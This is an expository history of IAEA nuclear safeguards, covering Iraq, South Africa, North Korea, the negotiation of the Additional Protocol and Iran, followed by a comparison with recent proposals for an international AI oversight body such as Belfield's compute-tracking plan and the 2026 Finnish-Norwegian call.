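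*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) maps the site and marks the buildings that Iraq used for secret work. In buildings that inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, turned uranium into compounds for enrichment, built and ran calutrons, and worked on bomb parts.

An inspector on a routine visit could find everything in order at one of the reactors but had no right to enter the building next door. Iraq had never declared any nuclear material there, so the building was not among the agreed strategic points.

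Inspectors with access to all of Tuwaitha would have found the laboratories but not the larger plants, which Iraq had put elsewhere. Its other sites included calutron plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a centrifuge factory at Al Furat, and a weapons centre at Al Atheer.

### Law, caution and missing intelligence

Some of the failure came from the rules. Rosenthal and colleagues describe several gaps in INFCIRC/153, or in the way the IAEA and its members applied it, that helped Iraq:

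| What the IAEA did not routinely see | How it helped Iraq |
|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings on a declared site | Laboratory work at Tuwaitha |
| Uranium at the ore-processing stage | More than 100 tons of concentrate from Al Qaim fed a secret conversion plant |
| Small quantities exempted from safeguards | Research at Tuwaitha |
| Work that used no nuclear material | Manufacture of centrifuge rotors and calutron parts |
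| Imports of specialised equipment | Foreign power supplies, plant designs and centrifuge parts |
| New plants more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material | Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, all still under construction |

(Thorne writes that Iraq had also failed to report uranium imported from Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Iraq had declared those imports properly.)

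Despite these gaps, the programme as a whole was illegal. Iraq had promised to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and the plant at Tarmiya and the conversion plant at Al Jesira were already using undeclared uranium. On 18 July 1991 the Board of Governors found for the first time that a country had violated its safeguards agreement. Iraq, a Board member, cast the only vote against.

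The IAEA had also been slow to use its existing powers. It could recheck a plant's design after the plant opened, but it rarely did. It did not systematically review published information, although newspapers had speculated for years about secret work at Tuwaitha. The 180-day rule came from practice, since INFCIRC/153 left the deadline to the detailed arrangements with each country. Special inspections had come to seem so confrontational that a Director General would request one only with a compelling case.

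Governments were the most likely source of such a case. At least one had suspected Tarmiya before the Gulf War. In the year before that war, several were tracking and intercepting purchases for the centrifuge programme, but none gave the IAEA the evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that this evidence may not have pointed to a specific place inspectors could visit. They also doubt that even a tip about Tarmiya a year earlier would have justified a special inspection. Fischer adds that Western governments had favoured Iraq during its war with Iran, which may have helped it avoid scrutiny. But governments also seem to have lacked the most important information, because they expected centrifuges and were surprised by the calutrons.

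The main cause probably differed by site. At Tarmiya, missing information mattered most, since inspectors had full access in May 1991 and still could not prove what the plant was for. At Tuwaitha, the legal limits on access probably mattered more. Inspectors were already visiting the site before the war, when the secret laboratories still had their equipment, and a walk through those buildings might have exposed them.

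### South Africa opens its doors

South Africa had been running enrichment plants outside safeguards, and many people assumed that it had built bombs. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. The same month, the General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration of nuclear material was complete. The IAEA had never checked a whole country so thoroughly.

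South Africa's government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and use methods that its agreement did not require. A team of senior inspectors looked into discrepancies in the inventory and two suspicious sites. One was a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, which the South Africans had covered with a concrete pad that they used for vehicle maintenance. The other was an abandoned nuclear laboratory just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research centre.

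South Africa left its weapons programme out of its first report. It arguably had no duty to mention the programme if it no longer had any bombs or undeclared material. In 1993 it announced that it had made six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and invited the IAEA to verify this. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that the inspectors' questions contributed to the decision to disclose the programme. The agency added weapon experts to its team, and South Africa let them interview former managers and workers.

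The inspectors found no indication that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Even this cautious conclusion required exceptional access. South Africa had given up its weapons before the inspectors arrived, so it had little reason to resist once it had admitted having them. The case gave the agency practice in checking whether an inventory was complete, but it could not show whether the same methods would work on a government that still had something to hide.

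### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for selling it power reactors, which never arrived. It was supposed to have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but the agreement didn't take effect until April 1992. In May it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a small reactor it had built itself at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant. It also included a 50-megawatt reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have produced as much as 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year.

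The North Koreans showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said they had extracted it all in a single reprocessing run in 1990, from a few dozen damaged fuel rods, and had not removed any other fuel from the reactor.

The inspectors tested this story by sampling the plutonium and wiping the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers had handled it, for traces of reprocessing. The results pointed to several reprocessing runs rather than one. The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the plant's waste. The two should have matched if they came from the same fuel, but they did not. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the inspectors could not tell from the measurements whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

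The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded as much as the reactor's entire core in 1989. It gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. They looked like waste stores, and somebody had tried to hide them with trees and other camouflage. Samples of the waste could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the inspectors asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military.

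Blix then formally requested a special inspection. The IAEA had carried out only one before, when Romania asked it to clear up activities under an earlier government. The American images left the Board "stunned to silence", as Rosenthal and colleagues put it. A year earlier, governments had disagreed about whether the agency should use national intelligence, and the Board had left it out of its decision on special inspections. (Scheinman writes that the Board did endorse its use, but the meeting records cited by Rosenthal and colleagues show that Germany and Belgium complained about the omission.)

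The dispute moved quickly after that:

- On 25 February 1993 the Board backed Blix and called on North Korea to admit the inspectors.
- On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT.
- On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" it to comply.
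- On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

(Fischer and Rosenthal and colleagues both say that the Board gave North Korea three months to comply. If so, the Board did not wait for its own deadline.)

The Security Council's response was mild. In January 1992 its president had declared, on behalf of its members, that they would take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of a violation, but they had never made this commitment binding.

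North Korea continued to obstruct inspections, and in May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors that would cost about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. Fischer infers that Washington could tolerate doubts about how much plutonium North Korea had already made but could not accept it making more.

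The Board could report North Korea's refusal of a special inspection, but the request did not get anyone into the buildings. The IAEA had done its own part well under an ordinary INFCIRC/153 agreement, but its task was easier than in Iraq. The old assumption that secret work would show up at declared plants was correct at Yongbyon, where the suspected activities had taken place at or beside such plants, whereas Iraq had kept its main production separate. North Korea is therefore weak evidence that the agency could by then have found a programme like Iraq's.

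### More than an Iraq shock

The order of events supports giving Iraq the main credit for starting the reforms that followed, though people often credit it alone. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections and, as Scheinman explains, made clear that this right covered undeclared sites. At that point North Korea had not yet submitted its list of nuclear material, and South Africa had not admitted to its bombs.

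Iraq is also the only one of the three cases that clearly fits the definition of a shock as the exposure of something safeguards had missed. The disputed North Korean plutonium dated from before the IAEA began inspecting the plants that made it, and inspectors caught North Korea's false account within months. North Korea alarmed governments by showing that a country could refuse an inspection and bargain over the consequences. In South Africa, the inspectors were responding to a government that had decided to disarm.

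The three cases also pointed towards different remedies. Iraq showed that inspectors needed to see more places and know more about what a country was buying and building. In South Africa, they gained experience of how much access they needed to judge whether a country's declaration was complete. North Korea suggested that they needed a way to visit unexpected places without starting an international crisis each time, because special inspections were too confrontational for everyday use. None of the cases settled how much extra inspection governments should accept in their own countries.

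Even in Iraq, exposure was only one of the conditions that made reform possible. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that military defeat left Iraq unable to influence the IAEA's deliberations. The Cold War had just ended, and all five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the Board's resolution against Iraq. If Iraq's programme had come to light in peacetime, Iraq could have refused inspectors entry, as North Korea did, and the Board might have had only a defector's account and some photographs of discs.

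## From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

In 1991 Hans Blix told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq had shown ways to give safeguards "sharper teeth". According to Rosenthal and colleagues' three-volume history, which follows the reform draft by draft, he asked for more information (including data on exports), access to places under reasonable suspicion, and access to the Security Council. He also wanted more surprise inspections and easier visas, because applying for a visa before each trip gives the state advance notice.

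The Board could not oblige the Security Council to act, so the reforms of the next six years dealt almost entirely with information and access.

### What the Board agreed in 1992 and 1993

The secretariat began with powers it thought it already had. In November 1991 it asked the Board to confirm that it could carry out special inspections at undeclared places. It also said that Blix would set up a small unit to assess information about each country from scientific journals, export data and any intelligence governments chose to share. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them "only [to] occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell whether the Board expected few violations or wanted to keep the power as a last resort.

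The reaffirmation met little opposition, partly because the secretariat had cleared it with governments beforehand. Governments were more worried about a proposal to make them report new plants earlier. Under the old practice, which had helped Iraq, countries sent the IAEA a plant's design between 30 and 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The secretariat wanted to hear about a plant as soon as a government decided to build it. Germany, Canada, Egypt and Cuba replied that it would be hard to say which information mattered so early in a project. India and Zaire called such early information trivial and expensive to collect. Argentina and Brazil suggested sending it in stages, and the Board's decision of 1992 took that form:

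1. The country sends preliminary information when it decides to build the plant.
2. It sends a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts.
3. It sends another, describing the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

Under this rule, Iraq would have had to declare the enrichment plants it was still building in 1991. But the deadline was part of the detailed arrangements that each country negotiates with the IAEA, so the Board could only call on countries to change it.

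The secretariat's most ambitious early proposal, from January 1992, shrank much further. It would have required countries to report their production, stocks, imports and exports of nuclear material, starting with uranium ore concentrate, and of specialised equipment. Inspectors would have checked that exported equipment had arrived and was being used as declared. France said such reports on uranium might have prevented the events in Iraq. Canada was glad when Blix put off the inspections, and Russia, China and the United States doubted they would achieve much.

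By February 1993 the proposal covered only imports and exports of nuclear material and exports of equipment. Participation was voluntary, and there was no right to inspect anything. Mexico had objected that using the Nuclear Suppliers Group's equipment list would endorse the rules of a small group of exporters. The Board eventually used the list "for reasons of convenience only", and developing countries made sure any later changes to it would need the Board's approval.

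### Programme 93+2 and the legal split

In April 1993 the IAEA's standing group of outside experts recommended a broader set of measures. The group also proposed that the agency could drop some of its routine visits to spent fuel if it became better at finding secret reprocessing plants, because spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until somebody reprocesses it. Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl". Spain refused to consider any reform that needed a substantial budget increase.

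The secretariat set up Programme 93+2 that November to work out what the recommendations would cost, whether they would work and whether they were legal. The name came from its start in 1993 and its two-year deadline. The programme had a manager, six task officers and representatives from the legal and external relations divisions.

The programme's field trials tested environmental sampling, a method inspectors had first used in Iraq to search for traces of nuclear material. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. By February 1995 trials were under way in 12 countries. The secretariat concluded that sampling at a nuclear site or in its immediate surroundings was a powerful way to detect undeclared activities there. It reached no conclusion about sampling far from a site, which Britain had doubted would work from the start.

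The programme also mapped the ways a country could make a bomb, and the equipment and activities that would indicate each one. France complained that collecting data and feeding it into computers "would become an end rather than a means".

In March 1995 the Board declared that comprehensive safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a country's declarations, but this left open the means of doing so. One view was that an agreement obliging the IAEA to look for undeclared material must also give it the powers to do so. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Spain came closest to this view and suggested that the Board might simply adopt a new interpretation of INFCIRC/153. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading. The secretariat urged prudence because each country's agreement was a contract between two parties that neither could reinterpret alone.

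That May, the secretariat divided its proposals into Part 1, which it could carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2, for which it needed new legal authority. In June the Board took note of its plan to start on Part 1. A fuller list from 1996 shows where the secretariat drew the line:

| | Existing agreements | New authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Past nuclear work; research using nuclear material; early designs of new plants | Research without nuclear material; other buildings on nuclear sites; equipment manufacture; uranium mines |
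| Access | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | Mines, research centres, equipment makers and some other places |
| Environmental samples | Wherever inspectors could already go | Other places |
| Equipment | Unattended instruments and remote monitoring | Satellite links in countries that did not already have them |

The existing rules covered only part of the access to a whole nuclear site; the rest required new authority. The rules allowed some of this access for design checks and for the first inspections in a country, but not for routine inspections.

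Most of the measures aimed at a programme like Iraq's were in the right-hand column. The main exception was environmental sampling. Its legal basis was a 1971 clause in INFCIRC/153 that let inspectors use "other objective methods" once these had been shown to work. The clause did not, however, let inspectors use new techniques in more places.

### Who resisted, and what they got

The secretariat circulated a first draft protocol in November 1995 and submitted a third draft to the Board in 1996. The United States, frustrated after five years of talks, wanted the Board to adopt it. Most other governments wanted to go through the text themselves. The Board set up a drafting committee that June, after twelve hours of debate over two days. According to the IAEA, the chairman called for a balance between the agency's need for information and access and each country's legitimate interests and constitutional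 obligations.

The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997 and met 55 times, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. A Brookhaven paper, *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, says the talks were short because the secretariat's draft was already fairly complete. Governments had also disposed of some of the most contentious proposals before the committee met:

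| What the secretariat proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Routine checks that exported equipment had arrived and was in use | Exporters report sales, and importers confirm them if asked |
| Reports on dual-use equipment, which the United States strongly supported | Neither of the protocol's two lists includes it |
| Information on commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites | Dropped in May 1995, then restored in a weaker form, with answers only on request |
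| Access to companies that make nuclear equipment | Kept, but only to settle a question or inconsistency |

No Board member had spoken against the proposal about activities near nuclear sites when the secretariat dropped it. The official records omit private conversations, so they are a poor guide to who was responsible for the decision.

Brazil's objection to opening up manufacturers was more specific. One of its nuclear plants bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies that also worked in many non-nuclear industries, and all of these companies might have to admit inspectors. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this with the secretariat's earlier assurance that special inspections were unlikely, and warn that both assurances set a high bar for access.

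Brazil and China also wanted to limit access outside nuclear sites to cases where the IAEA had found an inconsistency. They lost, and the IAEA needs only a question to seek such access. Brazil also proposed that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 countries had concluded one. If the committee had agreed, no protocol would have taken effect for years. By mid-December 1999 only eight were in force, according to a supplement to the IAEA Bulletin (1999).

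Developing countries feared that money for safeguards would come out of technical assistance. India, Pakistan and Israel had only item-specific agreements, so they wanted to make sure that nothing in the protocol would apply to them, and they succeeded.

The most common complaint was about equality. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the Board's debate of June 1996, 28 asked who else would have to accept the new measures. Germany and Japan had made the same objection to INFCIRC/153 about 25 years earlier. The remedy was similar too. The United States, Britain and France offered to accept some of the measures at civil plants, and Russia said it would consider doing so. China refused at first but eventually accepted the parts that concerned its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

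American pressure and American concessions both mattered. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the German researcher Oliver Meier, who says Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Hirsch (2004) names Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain as opponents of a stronger draft, and credits the breakthrough to Clinton's commitment to apply the measures in the United States. With that commitment, the United States signalled to competitors that it would not seek a commercial advantage over them. Canada's position may have been more mixed than Hirsch suggests, because in June 1996 it had defended stronger safeguards as good for industry.

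On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the committee's text, INFCIRC/540, without changes. Australia became the first country to sign a protocol that September.

### What the protocol requires

A country that adopts the Additional Protocol keeps its INFCIRC/153 agreement and takes on further duties, mainly an expanded declaration that describes its whole nuclear programme rather than just its nuclear material. The declaration covers uranium mines, waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, research on the fuel cycle, plans for future plants, and the use of every building on a nuclear site.

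Two lists in the Additional Protocol cover nuclear-related activities and equipment. Each year, a country reports the scale of operations at every place that carries out a listed activity, such as making centrifuge parts, and each quarter it reports its exports of listed equipment (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). The IAEA can then compare these exports with the importing country's declaration, which gives it evidence that the importing government does not control.

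Governments cannot always know what private companies are doing, and some constitutions protect owners from searches. For private research and some other matters, the protocol therefore requires states only to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

Inspectors can check the declaration through complementary access. Unlike a special inspection, this does not start with a finding that the country has given the IAEA too little information. The rules depend on the place:

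- On a nuclear site, inspectors can ask to see any building without first having a reason for suspicion. The same applies to mines and to other places with declared nuclear material that routine inspections do not cover.
- At a declared research centre or equipment maker without nuclear material, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.
- Elsewhere in the country, they can ask to take environmental samples at a place they name. If the government cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

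The European Union had asked for 24 hours' notice of every visit. The final text gives a country at least 24 hours in most cases, but only two hours if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. In exceptional cases, the notice can be shorter than two hours. When the IAEA has a question, it must normally give the government a chance to explain before visiting.

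Managed access protects secrets during a visit. A company might cover a machine or keep inspectors away from a control panel to hide a manufacturing process or information that could help somebody build a bomb. The idea came from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to establish that there are no undeclared activities, but inspectors and their hosts can still disagree on site about what access that work requires.

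In wide-area sampling, inspectors collect air, water or soil across a region, rather than at a single place, to look for a facility whose location they do not know. The protocol allows this only after Board approval of the technique and consultation with the country concerned.

### A hidden centrifuge workshop

Suppose a country with one declared research reactor sets up a workshop on an industrial estate to make centrifuge rotors. The workers shape metal tubes, balance them and spin them in a test stand, all without using uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues note that this work normally comes long before an enrichment plant starts up, so finding it would give other countries early warning.

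Under INFCIRC/153 alone, the country doesn't have to tell the IAEA about the workshop. The workshop has no nuclear material, so the accounts at the reactor balance. The early-design rule of 1992 applies only if the country has accepted it, and only once the government decides to build the enrichment plant. Until that decision, the country may be planning a bomb without breaking its agreement. If another government passes on a tip, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, but it would need a strong case.

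With the protocol in force, the country has to report the workshop every year. A government that wants to keep the workshop secret will leave it out of the report, but doing so now breaches the protocol.

Whether and how inspectors might find the workshop depends on what the country buys and where it builds. If it buys finished rotors abroad to copy, the exporter's quarterly report may show a sale that the country's declaration does not account for. If it buys only high-strength metal and a general-purpose machine tool, neither list covers them. If it had put the workshop in an unused building beside the reactor, as Iraq did with its laboratories at Tuwaitha, inspectors visiting the reactor could ask to see that building at two hours' notice.

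Inspectors first need a lead to the workshop on the industrial estate. If they get one, they put their question to the government. If the answer is unconvincing, they give 24 hours' notice and take samples, which are clean because the workshop has never handled uranium. If this does not settle the question, the protocol lets them look around, but the workers may already have removed the test stand, as Iraq did with its calutron equipment in June 1991.

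The protocol is more effective once the country starts testing its centrifuges with uranium, because uranium particles are much harder to remove than machines. Before then, it mainly makes the workshop illegal and gives the IAEA an ordinary way to ask about it. Inspectors are still likely to need information from somebody else to find the right building.

### Would it have happened without Iraq?

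Almost nothing in the protocol was under formal discussion before 1991. The UN commission had drafted procedures for finding secret plants in 1947, and the IAEA's staff had talked informally about the problem in the 1960s, but no government had asked for an expanded declaration. Mayhew (2023) traces the discussions behind the equipment lists to before Programme 93+2, citing a proposal in January 1993. The secretariat had made its first such proposal a year earlier, but both came after the discoveries in Iraq. Exporters had published lists of sensitive equipment since the 1970s, but used them to decide when to demand safeguards rather than to inform the IAEA.

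Existing agreements already provided for many measures that the agency had hardly used, such as unannounced inspections, special inspections and repeated checks of a plant's design. Lawyers still disagree about how much further those agreements went. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post, argues that the record supports a narrow reading of the IAEA's right to look for undeclared material under INFCIRC/153. Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's senior safeguards lawyer, takes the opposing side.

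The record does not settle the matter, because governments mostly avoided it. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the secretariat and member countries either wanted explicit authority or were ready to assume they needed it, which avoided a long argument. They add that the protocol's existence now makes it politically hard to claim the same powers without one. Even if verifying completeness was always part of the purpose of safeguards, that purpose alone did little to help inspectors gain access to buildings, and in 1996 the secretariat listed most of the means of verification as needing new authority.

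Some of the reform would probably have come even without Iraq's secret enrichment programme. The IAEA's budget had hardly grown since the late 1980s, while new agreements with Argentina, Brazil and the former Soviet republics brought many more plants under safeguards. Remote monitoring and closer work with national inspectorates were attractive because they saved money.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also evidence that Iraq's nuclear programme was not the only reason governments accepted stronger nuclear safeguards. At about the same time, they agreed to intrusive inspections of their chemical industries under a treaty they had negotiated separately over many years. This suggests that the end of the Cold War had made them more willing to accept inspections generally, and some of that willingness might eventually have extended to nuclear safeguards.

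The off-site access and the reports on manufacturing seem much less likely to have passed without Iraq. Even after the discoveries there, the Board rejected routine checks on exported equipment, and Germany and Japan had to be persuaded to accept a weaker package. Without Iraq as evidence of failure, the secretariat would have had to ask both countries for the same concessions using an argument it had not made in public for thirty years.

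The early dates fit the shock account. The Board found Iraq in violation in July 1991, and the secretariat made its first proposals four months later. But the protocol took nearly six years, and North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 helped keep up the pressure for reform.

The shock account explains the concessions less well. If alarm over Iraq had been enough, the industrial countries would have agreed without getting much in return. They got short equipment lists, protection for commercial secrets, a promise that the nuclear powers would accept some of the burden, and the prospect of fewer routine inspections. Rosenthal and colleagues say that the protocol could not have passed without the nuclear powers' offers. The discoveries in Iraq therefore explain why governments came to negotiate about undeclared activities, but much of what they agreed came from the bargain.

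The view that these changes were planned in advance explains the tools already in INFCIRC/153, including the clause that let inspectors take environmental samples, but it doesn't explain the protocol itself. The agreements of the 1970s made no provision for one, and the IAEA could not impose it on the countries that had signed them.

### A voluntary protocol, and Iran

Each country decides whether to adopt the protocol. In March 2009, 85 countries without nuclear weapons had done so. The latest count, in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's table for 2024, is 137, or about three-quarters of the countries with comprehensive agreements. Rosenthal and colleagues found in 2009 that most countries outside the protocol had little nuclear industry, but that Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico each had more than one nuclear facility.

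The nuclear powers have Additional Protocols too, with more limited aims. The US protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2021). The protocol's stated purpose is to help the IAEA develop better methods for use in countries without nuclear weapons.

Iran shows what a voluntary protocol can achieve and how easily a government can abandon it. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2006 when the Board voted to report the country to the Security Council. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six powers. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three places Iran had never declared, two of which it had refused to let them enter for months, and found particles of processed uranium. Those particles led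 to the Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025.

By then the inspectors no longer had these powers. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, under a law its parliament had passed after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist. Iran also stopped following the early-design rule of 1992. In 2022 it removed cameras that the IAEA had used under the deal, including some at centrifuge workshops. The agency later reported that it could not work out how many rotors and centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

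Since Iran had never ratified the protocol, it could say it was only ending a voluntary measure. Ratification would have made the halt a clearer breach, but it probably would not have changed the decision. Iran was using access as leverage to get sanctions lifted, and the protocol has no penalties of its own.

The next loss was more serious, because it affected inspections that Iran was still legally bound to accept. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran had declared and they had measured before the strikes. In 2026, Iran said that inspections could not resume until the United States removed its military threat, according to the Associated Press report relayed by JNS. Checking the uranium again would require only the access that Iran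 accepted in its comprehensive agreement of 1974, not an Additional Protocol.

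## Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and the history each relies on

The IAEA's Statute obliged no member to admit an inspector, and the agency took forty years to get a protocol for finding undeclared activities. People who want a similar body for AI draw on different stages of that history. Some want a strong inspectorate from the start, like today's agency, which can report cases to the Security Council. Others see the IAEA as an agency that started weak and grew stronger. It can also serve as an example of an agency that began by promoting a technology, through technical help to members, and later gained control functions such as inspection.

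The comparison became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI would probably need something like an IAEA, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They described a strong inspectorate without explaining how the IAEA had gained its powers. A month later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the growing number of proposals since then.

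### What the body would do

An international AI body could follow a model other than the IAEA. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals into seven models, including panels that build scientific consensus, bodies that enforce restrictions and bodies that respond to emergencies. A call by political leaders in September 2026 and a letter by scientists that October both ask for a body that sets standards, but neither states plainly that the body should have its own inspectors.

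Some proposals include licensing. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, would leave low-risk AI alone and put higher-risk AI under coordinated regulation and licensing, with tighter conditions for the riskiest systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models. The IAEA has never licensed a reactor, because governments do that themselves. An international body that issued licences would more closely resemble the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in 1946 but never created.

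| Task | Who proposes it for AI | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | The leaders' call and the scientists' letter | The safeguards rules from INFCIRC/26 onwards |
| Inspect | OpenAI in 2023; Belfield, at a late stage | Inspections under the IAEA's Statute |
| License | CIGI; Canada's AI minister | Licences for "safe" activities in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| Record incidents | The scientists' letter | The IAEA's work on nuclear safety, which is separate from safeguards |
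| Share benefits | Belfield | Eisenhower's bank and the IAEA's technical assistance |

### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

The most detailed plan is in Belfield's paper on four institutions, dated September 2024, which appeared online in July 2025. Nuclear inspectors count fissile material because nobody can make a bomb without it. Belfield would similarly have AI inspectors track computing power, because he assumes the most capable systems will keep needing the most of it. Training such a system takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. He adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

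Regulators would concentrate on training runs above a threshold. Belfield takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. (The European Union's AI Act sets its own threshold ten times lower.) His four institutions could then build on one another:

1. Each government makes its companies report large training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Later it might require approval in advance and send auditors into data centres.
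2. An International AI Agency grows out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. It starts with evaluations, develops safeguards through international summits, monitors whether countries comply, and only then tries out inspections of data centres.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the NPT, stops countries from importing the best chips unless they comply with the agency's safeguards. It begins with a registry that gives every chip an identity number, followed by random audits.
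4. The United States and its allies build the most advanced systems together at a few secure sites. Agreements with adversaries come last.

One method he describes for checking data centres loosely resembles the use of seals and cameras. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. In 1970, West Germany and Japan similarly wanted a way to show inspectors that nothing was missing without showing them how the plant worked.

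Belfield relies mainly on the version of IAEA history in which a weak agency grew. He accepts that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, but writes that "progress is incremental and evolutionary and the first steps have already been taken". He also draws on the IAEA's role as a promoter of nuclear technology, because he wants the AI agency to have a dual mandate, with research and benefit-sharing alongside safeguards.

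Belfield's plan is gradual, but it reverses the order in which safeguards grew. The IAEA began with small reactors and moved to large plants later. Belfield would begin with the largest training runs and raise the threshold over time so that smaller runs stay exempt. The first stage is modest only in that it would require little of companies. Starting with the largest runs makes sense if the largest systems are the most dangerous, but inspectors would then make their early mistakes where mistakes would do the most harm.

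Other parts of the nuclear record are closer to Belfield's proposal. In the 1960s the United States handed the inspections in its bilateral agreements to the IAEA, much as his national institutes would pass work to an international agency. His plan to start with allies resembles the early drafting of the Statute by eight Western-aligned governments. His condition on chip imports is the same exchange that the IAEA's founders hoped to make with uranium. They could not enforce it once suppliers were selling uranium directly, so Belfield's plan depends heavily on chips staying as hard to get elsewhere as he says they are.

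"Already taken" was also too confident. One of the first steps Belfield counted was the 2023 American executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institutes that are supposed to grow into an agency also need their governments' cooperation. In October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This is the kind of progress Belfield expects, but the administration had itself been holding it back.

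### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the United Nations in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

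The Finnish announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The call stayed open, and the count later grew. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, were therefore missing, whereas both nuclear superpowers had helped to write the IAEA's Statute.

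The comparison to the IAEA comes from Støre, who made it to the Norwegian outlet VG, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call itself does not mention the IAEA. The leaders list standards and verification together as tasks for the institution and describe no weaker stage before them, so the call is closest to the idea of a strong inspectorate from the start. However, the phrase "explore creating" does not commit anyone to establishing one.

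The call leaves open what "enable verification" means. The institution might send its own inspectors, or it might only help national institutes check one another's work. This choice determines whether an international body can reach its own conclusions. The IAEA and Euratom argued over much the same choice in the early 1970s.

Press summaries made the request sound firmer. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that sets binding standards and carries out checks. In Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's (2026) summary, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, states would meet when an AI system reached a certain level of capability, which the leaders did not specify, even if nobody had done anything wrong. The IAEA's Board has no such trigger, because a country that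 becomes able to build a bomb has not broken any agreement by doing so.

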